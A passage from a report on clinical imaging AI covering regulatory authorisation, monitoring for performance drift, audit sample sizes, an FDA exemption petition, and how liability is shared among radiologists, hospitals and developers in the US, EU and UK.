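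The ACR has become stricter in practice since its 2024 joint statement with the RSNA. Its 2026 practice parameter assigns the use of imaging AI to a physician who could do the task unaided, which would let few films go unseen by such a physician. The RSNA has issued no comparable rule, though its journal published Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal to let AI clear normal scans. The 2024 statement remains the two organizations' latest joint position.

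### What regulators have authorised

In the United States, autonomous diagnosis from images is best established in eye care. After IDx-DR in 2018, the FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in November 2022, the latter for the same kind of patient and the same camera as the original IDx-DR (Innolitics, 2022). The makers of AEYE-DS have since published three pivotal studies of more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026). These tools all answer a narrow question from a standard photograph, and the result leads to a clear next step, which may explain why they came first.

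The FDA is also considering broader systems. Axios reports that in August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on whether to assess devices based on generative AI in roughly the way examiners assess physicians. The paper does not authorise any devices. Axios also names Utah as a place where autonomous AI care may spread before anyone has settled the rules.

In the European Union, ChestLink has a CE mark in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class, and DERM has one in Class III. According to Sectra (2026), the certificate confirms that a device complies with EU device rules and permits its sale in the European Economic Area. It does not require hospitals to leave X-rays unread, and national rules on who may report them can be stricter.

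Great Britain still accepts CE-marked devices, so devices with these certificates can be sold there too. But two English hospitals, in Kettering and Northampton, still require a clinician to examine every one of the 62,661 chest X-rays they have run through AI since November 2024, according to *క్యాన్సర్‌ను ముందే పసిగడుతున్న ఏఐ!*, an article in the Telugu newspaper Sakshi.

In November 2026, ahead of the RSNA's annual meeting, Sectra (2026) announced that it would demonstrate "autonomous and semi-autonomous AI for chest X-ray" at its stand. The stand was to show both released and upcoming functions. ChestLink has been on sale in Europe for years, but for the US the company states only that it is planning FDA clearance "for selected applications", which it does not name. When Sectra (2026) agreed to buy Oxipit in March, it likewise said it would continue selling in Europe while seeking approval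 elsewhere. Neither announcement shows that a US hospital may let ChestLink clear a normal film today without a radiologist reading it.

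## Monitoring, updates and withdrawal after deployment

A hospital tests a tool for a few weeks and may then use it for years. During that time, the scanners, patients, doctors' habits and software can change, so the hospital needs a way to notice when the acceptance test result no longer holds. This need is greatest for autonomous products, because no specialist sees their mistakes during routine work.

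### Drift and its sources

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time. The ACR defines it more narrowly, as gradual degradation, but performance can also improve, or change suddenly when the tool is updated. The remedy depends on the cause.

| What changes | Example for the pneumothorax tool | Who is best placed to trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new detector produces sharper films, and the tool mistakes skin folds for the edge of a lung | Medical physicist |
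| Patients | The hospital opens a trauma unit, and prevalence there is 10% | Data scientist |
| Practice | Emergency doctors start to look for pneumothorax with ultrasound | Specialists and emergency doctors |
| Software | An update replaces the model | IT staff, from the version log |

A change in the patient population can change the workload even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At 10% prevalence, a larger share of the alarms is correct, but someone has to handle 1,350 alarms per 10,000 films instead of 670.

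A change in practice is the hardest to notice from the data. Suppose half of the 200 pneumothoraces are obvious, and the tool flags all 100 of them and 80 of the other 100. If doctors start finding the obvious ones by ultrasound and no longer X-ray those patients, the tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, even though the scanners and software haven't changed. A data scientist would see only fewer alarms, which an emergency doctor could easily explain.

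Changes of this kind occurred during both the British and German breast screening studies described earlier. The researchers were watching closely, but an ordinary department may not be.

### Inputs, agreement and accuracy

Hospitals use the word "monitoring" for three different measurements.

Input monitoring covers details such as the scanner model, the protocol and the share of films the tool rejects. Simple counts of outputs, such as the share of films flagged, are easy to add. None of this requires knowing the correct answers, so IT staff, physicists and data scientists can do all of it.

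Monitoring of agreement compares the tool's output with the radiologist's report. This is also cheap, because the radiologist writes the report anyway.

Accuracy monitoring compares the AI's output with a reference standard. It is the only one of the three kinds of monitoring that measures sensitivity and specificity, and it requires specialists' time, a later test or months of follow-up.

Counting alarms is a good way to detect a rise in false alarms but a poor way to detect a fall in sensitivity. The example tool raises 670 alarms per 10,000 films, and chance alone would move that number by about 25 in either direction. If specificity fell from 95% to 93%, there would be 866 alarms, a jump that would be obvious on a chart. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, there would be 650, which looks like ordinary fluctuation, although the tool would be missing twice as many patients.

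### Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs the largest attempt to monitor agreement across many hospitals, a registry called Assess-AI. It introduced the registry at the RSNA's 2024 meeting and published the technical framework in its own journal in 2026. The ACR says the registry covers a dozen uses of imaging AI, including pneumothorax.

The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* describe how the registry works. A hospital installs a program called ACR Connect, which collects the AI's results, the text of the radiology reports, patient demographics and technical data about each scan. The hospital removes identifying details except the scan date. A commercial language model then answers a question about each report, such as whether the radiologist reports bleeding in the skull, with "positive" or "negative". The registry compares that answer with the AI's result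 and calculates how often the two agree. The hospital sees its own rate beside the national rate and the rate for similar facilities. DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* adds that staff can also pull up the cases in which the AI and the report disagree and review them locally.

The best reason to join the registry is that it lets a hospital compare its results with those of others. If agreement drops everywhere in the week after an update, the new version is the likely cause. If it drops at only one hospital, the cause is probably local, and a physicist can start by checking the scanners. A hospital could not tell these two cases apart from its own data alone. A shared service also suits departments that cannot afford to build their own. Christoph Wald, who chairs the College's informatics commission, told Health Imaging, in *ACR Assess-AI national data registry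 tracks performance of clinical algorithms*, that sparing each practice from duplicating this work is part of the purpose. But useful benchmarks require enough members, and Radiology Business' undated article *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported only four health systems fully live, with dozens more preparing to join.

The College calls the language model's answers a "surrogate ground truth", because no radiologist has annotated the cases and language models make mistakes. The reports are probably the larger weakness, since even a perfect language model would reproduce any omissions in them, like those in the Cambridge study. A hospital can reasonably treat a change in agreement as a reason to investigate, but 95% agreement does not mean 95% accuracy.

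### When the report depends on the output

Agreement with radiologists' reports is also a less reliable way for the hospital to check the AI if radiologists see its output before they write, because the output then influences their reports.

Suppose the pneumothorax tool has drifted, and its true sensitivity is now 70%. It flags 140 of 200 cases and misses 60. Radiologists see the flags and report 98% of the flagged cases, or about 137. How many of the other 60 they report depends on how carefully they still read unflagged films. A data scientist who treats the reports as correct would calculate:

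| Unflagged cases that radiologists find | Cases in the reports | Tool's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 54 of 60 (90%) | 191 | 72% |
| 36 of 60 (60%) | 173 | 79% |
| 18 of 60 (30%) | 155 | 88% |

The true figure is 70% in every row, but the tool appears to perform better the more the radiologists rely on it. In the last row, the hospital would see almost the same 88–90% as at launch, even though 42 patients went home with a pneumothorax that neither the tool nor the radiologist had reported. Automation bias therefore harms patients and also makes that harm harder to detect.

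The same effect can make a trend misleading. Radiologists came to reject fewer of the software's flags, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could not tell why. A registry would have recorded only better agreement.

### Ways to get an independent answer

The most direct solution is blinded re-reading, in which specialists read a sample of old films without seeing the AI's output or the first report. They also shouldn't know which films the tool cleared, because a reader who expects only normal films will find fewer abnormal ones. Mixing the sample into the ordinary worklist, along with some films known to be abnormal, mostly prevents this expectation. Specialists can still miss a faint sign that the first reader missed, so the method works better for catching lapses of attention than for films that are hard for everyone.

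A cheaper variant is to hide the output on a random 5% of new films, in effect a continuous silent trial. Radiologists report these films without the tool, so their reports are independent of it, and they get the unaided practice recommended earlier. However, patients in the 5% lose the benefit of triage, and 500 films out of 10,000 contain only about ten pneumothoraces, so several hospitals would have to pool their results to learn much about sensitivity.

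A later test, such as a CT a few hours after the X-ray, is a stronger reference standard, but an alarm can lead a doctor to order the CT. Suppose the tool flags 180 of 200 patients with a pneumothorax, a sensitivity of 90%, and that 40% of the flagged patients and 10% of the unflagged ones get a CT. The CTs will confirm 72 correct alarms and reveal 2 of the 20 misses, for an apparent sensitivity of 72/74, or 97%. A data scientist can correct for this by giving more weight to the unflagged patients who had a CT, but the corrected figure would be very uncertain because it would rest on only two misses.

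Cancer registries are the best source of outcome data for screening because they record cancers regardless of who finds them or how the AI scored them. But they are slow, and software that changes as often as PRAIM's will be several versions newer by the time the interval cancers are known. A programme can therefore use registry data to check whether its way of dividing cases was safe, but not to check last month's update. Pneumothorax has no such registry, so hospitals have to rely on re-reading and CT.

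### How many films to re-read

An audit sample is a set of past cases that specialists re-read to estimate the tool's error rate. If they find no misses, the true rate may still not be zero. With a true miss rate p, the chance that n films contain no miss is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n cases falls to 5% when np is about 3. A rate above 3/n would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the miss rate when none are found.

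| Films re-read with no miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A hospital that takes 100,000 chest films a year might let software report 10,000 of them as normal without a reader. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these cleared films contains a miss, specialists must re-read about 3,000 of them and find no missed abnormalities. At two minutes a film, this audit takes 100 of the 333 hours saved by leaving the 10,000 films unread, which still leaves a worthwhile gain. A hospital a fifth of that size clears only 2,000 films a year, so re-reading all of them would cancel the entire saving and still fall short of the 3,000 films needed.

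Specialists have to decide before an audit what counts as a miss. Judging by the Danish test in the previous section, an audit that counted every trivial abnormality would always find some. In the British test, about 1.5 in every 1,000 cleared films had a clinically significant finding. At that rate, re-reading 3,000 cleared films would reveal four or five on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1%. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the tool was clearing such films less often than it did in the British test.

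But even a good tool will often have a miss in the audit. If its true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, a sample of 3,000 films has only a 22% chance of containing no misses. After one miss, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need some 4,700 films to support the same claim. Auditors can also overlook misses. If they catch only 80% of them, a clean audit must cover 3,750 films instead of 3,000 to support the claim.

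These figures are for a tool whose performance is steady. To detect drift, the hospital has to spread the re-reading over the year, at 250 films a month. If the miss rate rose from 1 to 10 in 1,000, the next month's sample would have a 92% chance of containing at least one miss. If the rate only doubled, that chance would rise from 22% to 39%, and it would take many months to distinguish the change from chance variation. An audit of this size will catch a tool that has broken, but it will be slow to catch one that is gradually getting worse. Input monitoring can partly make up for this, because it may reveal the new detector or the new version before the audit shows its effects.

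### The medical physicist's share

Medical physicists already test scanners on a schedule, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets much of the international guidance on medical radiation, wants them to do the same for AI. In *Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (2026), the agency asks hospitals to introduce an AI system with the same rigour as a new CT or MRI machine, and lists routine performance testing among the physicist's tasks. The guidance runs from the first assessment of needs to decommissioning.

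The agency gives physicists more authority than the American College does. It wants a physicist and a physician to lead the team together, whereas the College requires a diagnostic imaging physician who can lead the process and has physicists contribute. The agency wrote its guidance for physicists, and their professional bodies endorsed it, so this emphasis is unsurprising. Joint leadership makes sense for drift in particular, because a physicist can show that images from one room have changed since a service visit, and a radiologist can judge whether the tool's new mistakes on those images matter. The agency also counts the manufacturer's representatives as essential members of the team, while the College would keep them out of decisions about their own product.

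Routine testing of a scanner relies on a phantom, an object with known properties that the physicist scans repeatedly. The closest equivalent for AI is a fixed set of films with known answers, such as the 439 from the acceptance test. If the hospital runs the same films through the tool every month and the tool's answers change, the software or its settings must have changed. The test doesn't measure how the tool performs on new scanners or new patients, so staff have to add recent films from time to time.

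### Updates and change control plans

In the United States, a developer that wants to change a cleared device substantially may need a new clearance. The developer can instead describe foreseeable changes, possibly including a different threshold, in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The developer can later make the planned changes without another submission. A plan for the pneumothorax tool might allow retraining on films from new makes of scanner, provided that the new version does at least as well as the old one on a specified test.

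The FDA has begun to build change control plans into its device categories. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*, an order that took effect on 17 June 2026 created a place in Class II for software that comes with such a plan and uses machine learning to make measurements on scans. Makers of similar software can now seek clearance by comparing their product with the first device of this type.

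A plan can determine whether the developer may release an update, but not whether the update suits a given hospital. A new version that raises average sensitivity can still do worse on films from one old portable machine. The ACR therefore encourages manufacturers to publish notes for each version that point out changes in performance for particular groups of patients. It also wants every practice to keep an inventory of its tools that records the exact version of each and the date it went live. Without that record, a practice cannot trace a change in the alarms to the update that caused it.

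Checking an update takes much less specialist time than the original test. The data scientist runs both versions on the 439 films and picks out the ones where their answers differ. If there are 20, a radiologist can review them in less than an hour and judge whether the new version has replaced trivial errors with serious ones. The hospital should ask for enough notice to do this before the switch, and for a way to go back to the old version.

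### Who can stop a tool

The American College of Radiology (ACR) wants the governance group's minutes to include withdrawal criteria for both rollback, the return to an earlier version, and sunsetting, the permanent retirement of a tool. Physicists can help define these criteria. In *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, its summary of the document, the ACR tells practices to define stop rules. A good stop rule specifies a number and an action. For example, a hospital might suspend software that clears films if a monthly audit finds two significant misses, if the share of cleared films leaves its usual range for a week, or if a new version arrives untested.

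The number of times radiologists override the tool could also trigger a rule, if someone records the overrides. The College suggests that monitoring data feeds also track how physicians interact with the outputs. The most useful record includes the tool's version, its original output, the radiologist's final answer and a short reason for the override. A sudden rise in overrides deserves an immediate look. A slow fall is ambiguous, for the reasons given above, so a department should re-read a sample of cases before treating it as an improvement.

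The hospital needs to give someone on duty the authority to suspend a tool, because a committee that meets once a month can't do so on a Saturday night. The radiologist who reads the films is the obvious choice, with IT staff able to suspend it for technical faults. It makes sense to let one person stop the tool but require the committee to restart it. If a radiologist suspends triage software by mistake, some films wait longer until Monday, but leaving a faulty tool on for the weekend may do more harm, especially if it clears films that nobody else will read.

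Switching off an autonomous tool also creates work. The films it used to clear go back to the radiologists, who may no longer have enough staff to read them. Someone has to decide how far back to re-read the films it already cleared. If the last clean audit was a month ago, the hospital in the example has about 830 cleared films to check, or 28 hours of reading. If it audits once a year, it may have 10,000, which is a good reason for small, frequent audits.

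The developer or the FDA may act before the hospital does. A recall does not always take a product off the market. In an April 2026 recall, the medical device company Baxter sent correction letters about a breathing device because users had not received an addendum to the instructions. The FDA put this recall in Class I, its most serious category (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026). A recall of AI software can likewise consist of a patch or a warning, which reaches the right people only if the hospital knows which version of the software it runs.

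Recalls are a poor way to detect drift, however, because somebody has to notice the fault and report it, which rarely happens. The American College of Radiology (2026), in its comments to the FDA on the petition discussed below, explains that a radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a finding writes the correct answer in the report and moves on to the next patient. Hardly anyone files a complaint in the FDA's database of device problems, which was not designed for gradual changes in performance. The absence of a recall is therefore weak evidence that a tool is still working well.

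### The petition to replace review with monitoring

If monitoring worked well enough, a regulator could let products onto the market with less testing and remove the bad ones later. Harrison.ai, a company that sells radiology AI, proposed a version of this to the FDA in October 2025, in the petition mentioned in the first section. The petition covered software that detects or diagnoses findings on scans, and triage software like the pneumothorax tool. According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2025), the proposal would let a manufacturer that already held one clearance for a related device sell further ones without a new 510(k), if it had a plan for monitoring after sale, was open about the product and trained its users. For triage software, the earlier clearance would have to be for triage software too.

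In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai claims that radiologists in Sydney or London can use software that checks for hundreds of findings at once, while those in Chicago cannot, and that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. It argues that this delay in access harms patients whose X-rays wait overnight. The company stood to gain from the change, but its point is fair, because a review that keeps out a useful product also does harm.

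The College passed on its members' concerns about the petition and listed the changes it would want if the FDA agreed, but it neither endorsed nor flatly opposed the petition. It argued that clearance in one area does not show that a company can build a safe product in another, so experience with chest X-rays should not open the way to chest CT. The members' most practical objection was that the work of checking devices would move to hospitals, and the College pointed out that US providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large centres might absorb the cost, but small practices would have to take the manufacturer's word.

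The College also wanted manufacturers to sell exempted devices only to sites that take part in an independent national registry, and gave Assess-AI as an example. It has a financial interest in this, because it charges sites $1,500 to $12,500 to take part, depending on size. The proposal would still have improved on the petition, which would have let each manufacturer judge its own monitoring plan. But a registry that measures agreement with reports has the weakness described above, even if participation is compulsory. The RSNA went further than the College and opposed the exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful.

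The law treats a petition of this kind as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days. The agency refused this one in a 16-page letter dated 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, gives the fullest account of the letter, and Harrison.ai confirms the refusal and quotes from it. The agency found that an earlier clearance does not prove that a manufacturer can competently develop its next device, and that the petition gave it no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan. It suggested change control plans as another way to achieve some of the petition's goals.

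The most important disagreement was over whether users would notice if a device got worse. The FDA's criteria can favour an exemption if users can readily detect a harmful change before it hurts anyone. The petition claimed that radiologists would detect such a change by looking at the images. The FDA replied that the patient's true condition is often unknown when the radiologist compares the image with the output. On a screening mammogram, for example, a physician needs a biopsy to be certain whether an alarm is correct. The arithmetic in this section supports the FDA. Radiologists would soon notice a flood of false alarms, but a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% does not show in the alarm counts and shows only partly in the reports, so a hospital can find it only by paying for an independent check.

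Over several years, the FDA put on hold every submission that it eventually cleared under one of the product codes. The reasons always included poor test methods or results, and many of the manufacturers already had a clearance. The FDA concludes that experienced companies still submit inadequate evidence, while Harrison.ai takes the holds as a sign that the agency asks for too much. The holds alone can't settle this, and it would help to know how many of the products changed before clearance and whether the changes made them safer or merely narrower. Harrison.ai proposes that the FDA track how often manufacturers drop findings from a product in response to the agency's questions, which would partly answer this.

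## Responsibility and liability of clinicians, hospitals and developers

The FDA refused the petition, so developers must still show that each new device is safe enough to sell. But clearance does not determine who is responsible if the device later harms a patient. When people call a doctor, hospital or developer "responsible" for an AI tool, they may mean in charge of a task, professionally accountable for a decision, or legally liable for harm.

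### Task ownership, accountability and liability

A person owns a task if it is their job to do it. An organisation assigns tasks through job descriptions, committee minutes and contracts, and can reassign them when it likes. In the pneumothorax example, a medical physicist might own the task of checking every new scanner.

Professional accountability is the obligation to justify a decision to a body that can restrict or withdraw a licence to practise. BMJ's *AI in healthcare* (2023) points out that clinicians are subject to such bodies in a way that developers are not. A radiologist can lose her licence for signing reports without looking at the images, while an engineer who releases a model trained on bad labels can lose his job but has no medical licence that a regulator could withdraw.

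Legal liability is the obligation to compensate someone for harm, and a party can be liable even if it did nothing wrong. An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, and in many countries a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

### One missed pneumothorax, four possible causes

Suppose a hospital uses the triage software from the earlier sections, and a man with chest pain has an X-ray there at ten in the evening. The film shows a small pneumothorax, but the radiologist reports it as normal and the man goes home. By morning the lung has collapsed under pressure, and he suffers lasting brain damage.

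| What went wrong | Who owned the failed task | Who is professionally accountable | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's labels counted small pneumothoraces as normal, so there was no alarm | The developer | The radiologist, for the reading; any physician who approved the labels | The developer; the radiologist or her employer |
| The hospital connected a new scanner without testing the tool on its films, and there was no alarm | The governance group and the physicist | The radiologist, for the reading; the physician who leads the group | The hospital; the radiologist or her employer |
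| The tool raised an alarm, and the radiologist dismissed it after a glance | The radiologist | The radiologist | The radiologist or her employer |
| The developer replaced the model without notice, and the new version missed the case | The developer | The radiologist, for the reading | The developer; the radiologist or her employer; perhaps the hospital, if it ignored warning signs |

The radiologist appears in every row because she still reads the films with triage software. If the hospital had let software clear normal films instead, no radiologist would have seen this film, and only the developer and the hospital would be responsible for the same labelling fault.

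The patient also has to show that the fault caused his injury. Without an alarm, the film stayed in the ordinary queue. If the radiologist opened it 20 minutes later and missed the faint line anyway, the developer will argue that an alarm would only have made the same mistake happen sooner. The patient's lawyer will reply that the radiologist would have looked harder at a flagged film. The software's intended use supports the developer's argument, since the developer sold it to reorder a list.

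The patient also cannot tell which row of the table applies to his case. His records contain a report with one radiologist's name on it, while the evidence for the other causes is in the hospital's version log, its acceptance test results and the developer's training files. A hospital that kept no inventory of versions may be unable to prove that an update was to blame, even when it was.

*Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a recent review, suggests that a physician may be liable as the final decision-maker, a healthcare organisation if it deploys an untested tool or fails to train its staff, and a developer if the system is flawed. Another recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, makes the developer responsible for defining the intended use, documenting limitations and validating updates. Neither explains how to divide liability when an error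 has two causes, as is usual when both the AI and the reader have missed a finding.

### The argument that review shifts risk to the clinician

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) begins with an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify the decision, and if the tool was right she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis of cancer.

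Their objection to relying on her approval can be spelled out in four steps:

1. It is fair to make someone answer for an error only if they had the knowledge and the control to prevent it.
2. A clinician who reviews outputs knows little about how the model works and has no control over its training, its updates or, often, its threshold.
3. A policy that treats her approval as the last safeguard makes her the guarantor of the model's safety anyway.
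4. The policy therefore moves the developer's risk onto the clinician.

*Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, which concerns advice that patients bring from chatbots, argues that accountability should follow control and role. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that endoscopists may be unable to inspect the training data, alter an update or detect drift on their own.

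But the second step fails to distinguish the model from its output. A radiologist who can't inspect the model can still look at the film, which is enough to judge most pneumothorax alarms. The endocrinologist can check the ultrasound too, but her difficulty is the consequences she would face for disagreeing. The argument therefore applies best to outputs that the clinician can't check, such as a risk score computed from hundreds of entries in a patient's record, and to faults that show up only across many patients.

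*Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) calls clinicians "liability sinks" when they absorb the consequences of other people's design decisions, as a heat sink draws heat away from an electronic component. The project behind the paper put British clinicians through simulated consultations about diabetes and childbirth, with actors as patients and six different forms of AI support. Both the clinicians and the actors expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. This shows how exposed clinicians feel, though a court might decide otherwise. The Medical Protection Society's foundation funded the project, and the society has a stake in the question because it defends doctors against claims.

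Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* complains that manufacturers use the reviewing clinician to move risk out of their products and keep the products in a lower risk class. It adds that manufacturers often don't make clear whether the clinician should rely on the output or first reach an independent view. Hardian is a consultancy whose clients include AI makers, among them the original developer of ChestLink, and it recommends that makers with enough evidence tell clinicians they can rely on the output.

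There are three main replies to Toro-Tobon and colleagues. One is that physicians already answer for decisions based on tools they cannot inspect. Hardly any doctors could explain the software in a CT scanner or blood analyser. But when a doctor acts reasonably on a wrong potassium result, the laboratory, not the doctor, normally answers for the analyser's calibration. The comparison supports holding clinicians responsible for how they use a result, and someone else for whether the machine works.

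Another reply is that only the clinician knows the patient. An adviser to Medical Protection argues in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (Rattan, 2025) that AI cannot fully understand a patient's values and circumstances, and that doctors cannot delegate consent or the discussion of uncertain outcomes to an algorithm. This is a good reason to hold the clinician accountable for fitting the AI's output to the patient, but knowing the patient does not help her detect a bad update to the AI.

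The third reply is that a clinician may always decline the output. This is true when the tool raises an alarm, but much less useful when it flags nothing, because there is then nothing to decline. A radiologist who distrusts that result can only read the film as if the tool did not exist. Declining also carries a legal risk, which was measured in the experiments described below.

The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 13 papers that keep responsibility with the clinician, and two that warn that vendors and workflow designers increasingly influence the decisions for which clinicians remain responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an adverse outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

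In our view, the argument shows that the clinician should not be the *final* guarantor, but it does not show that she should have no accountability at all. She should answer for her reading and for how she responds to an alarm. Those who can measure and change the model's error rate should answer for it.

### The American College of Radiology's liability clause

The American College of Radiology (ACR) is stricter with its own members. Under Resolution 13, practices and their qualified end-users are ultimately responsible and liable for the care they give with an AI tool, and the clause doesn't mention developers. The preview that the ACR circulated, apparently the earlier text, limited this liability to care by physicians under the practice's oversight. The later wording removes that limit.

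The clause realistically describes whom a patient is likely to sue first. It also fits the rest of the document, since a qualified end-user is much better placed to judge an output than the overloaded clinician Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe. By naming the practice as well as the physician, the College also puts liability on the party that chose the tool, tested it and set the workload.

The parameter is poorly suited to the labelling fault, because a practice could meet every requirement and still miss the fault if its own test shared the developer's mistake. Even then, the College can't release the developer from liability, because a professional society has no power to allocate it.

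Courts may consider the parameter even though the College does not present it as a legal standard of care. A footnote in the resolution cites an Arizona case, *Stanley v. McCarver* (2003), in which a concurring opinion described specialty societies' published standards as useful in deciding what duty a physician owes. A plaintiff could therefore cite the parameter against a hospital that skipped the acceptance test, or against a practice that used triage software to make diagnoses. The College accepts such "off-label" use only as an informed decision, and a practice will struggle to show that it made such a decision if it kept no record.

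The College also wants states to put the physician's role into law. Its *Model Legislative Language AI Qualified End User Working Draft* would require a qualified end-user to review all relevant AI output before anyone makes a care decision. It would also bar the hospital from pressuring that person to ignore or change a professional judgement. The proposal would give the reviewer authority, one of the four conditions for effective review described earlier, but it would forbid most autonomous use.

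### Law in the United States

US law has no special liability regime for medical AI, so patients rely on ordinary malpractice and product liability claims.

In a malpractice claim, the patient must show that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A physician breaches the duty by failing to do what a reasonably careful physician would have done in the circumstances. Lay jurors often decide this after hearing experts hired by each side. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. The average payment in radiology from 2010 to 2025 was $344,197.

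A product liability claim targets the developer, usually for a defective design or an inadequate warning. Such claims are harder to win because courts have not always treated software as a product, and because the learned intermediary doctrine lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn patients by warning the physician instead. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on generative AI, argues that the doctrine concentrates liability on clinicians and shields developers from failures that clinicians can rarely detect. If the instructions for the pneumothorax software mention weak performance on patients lying flat, the developer has a defence against the claim that it failed to warn. The doctrine gives the developer less protection against a claim of defective design, which might arise if the model was trained on wrong labels.

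FDA clearance does not generally protect the developer from patients' claims under state law. Most AI devices are cleared through the 510(k) route, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Supreme Court held that this route does not block such claims, because it tests equivalence to an older device more than safety.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on which decision-support software it regulates. According to the American College of Radiology, any function that analyses medical images to generate a diagnostic recommendation remains under FDA oversight. Software that gives a physician a single recommendation based on the text of the record and clinical guidelines may fall outside that oversight if it meets all the legal criteria. The pneumothorax tool is therefore a regulated device, while a program that reads the same patient's notes and suggests a CT scan may not be. If it is not,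 a hospital that buys it cannot cite an FDA review of its performance and has to rely more on its own tests to show that the program was fit for use.

The federal Mammography Quality Standards Act and its regulations require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so an American clinic could not legally let AI clear low-risk mammograms by itself, even if a trial showed that this was safe. The ACR also notes that some states may require the physician to report the AI's output.

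### Law in the European Union

The EU separates rules about how people must use AI from rules about who pays when it causes harm.

The EU AI Act treats most diagnostic AI as high-risk because such software is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Under Article 14, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, including by disregarding its output or stopping it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the deployer, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

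None of these high-risk duties applies to hospitals yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists separately, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date applies to the pneumothorax tool. Device law, data protection law and national malpractice law already apply.

National negligence law and the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, largely govern compensation. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so for some years two hospitals could use the same software under different liability law.

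Several of its changes would help the man with the missed pneumothorax:

- Software, including AI, counts as a product, and the manufacturer is liable for a defect whether or not it was careless.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after sale through updates under its control.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely.
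- The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient because someone else, such as a radiologist, also made a mistake.

The last rule answers much of the complaint that review shifts risk to clinicians, at least for financial risk. A developer with a defective product could not avoid liability to the patient by arguing that a doctor should have noticed the problem, though it could later seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

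The directive also creates a new risk for hospitals, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. A hospital that plans to retrain a model on its own patients' data without the developer's involvement should get legal advice first.

Liability also depends on national court procedure. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the physician met the standard of care. A radiologist there who overrode an alarm would have to convince another physician more than a jury.

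### Law and safety standards in the United Kingdom

In Britain, a doctor sued for negligence usually has a defence if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what she did and that opinion is logically defensible. Little such opinion exists yet on the use of AI. NHS hospitals normally pay for their employees' negligence, so a radiologist on an NHS contract is at greater risk of action by her regulator than of having to pay damages herself. It is uncertain whether stand-alone software counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and the new EU product liability directive does not apply in Great Britain.

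England specifies who must be responsible for safety work in more detail than most countries do. Two NHS standards cover digital health systems, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy the systems. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risk, to approve the safety documents. These include a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, and a safety case, which sets out the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

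For the pneumothorax tool, the manufacturer's officer might record the hazard "no alarm on a film from a patient lying flat", with delayed treatment as the possible harm. The log would also list a measure to control the risk, perhaps "a radiologist reads every film". The hospital's officer then has to check whether that holds locally, for example whether a radiologist reads the films taken at three in the morning or a junior doctor acts on them until eight.

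Here a developer can shift its risk to a clinician by writing "a clinician reviews the output" in a hazard log, which is much easier than fixing the model. Because the developer and the hospital each have an officer, the hospital's officer can refuse the transfer if the hospital doesn't have the staff. But the standards require the officer to be a clinician, not a specialist in the tool's task. A nurse or a general practitioner can run the process well and still not know that air collects at the front of the chest when a patient lies flat, so the officer needs a radiologist's advice on this tool.

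### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Most malpractice cases settle out of court or take years, so researchers have turned to experiments with invented cases.

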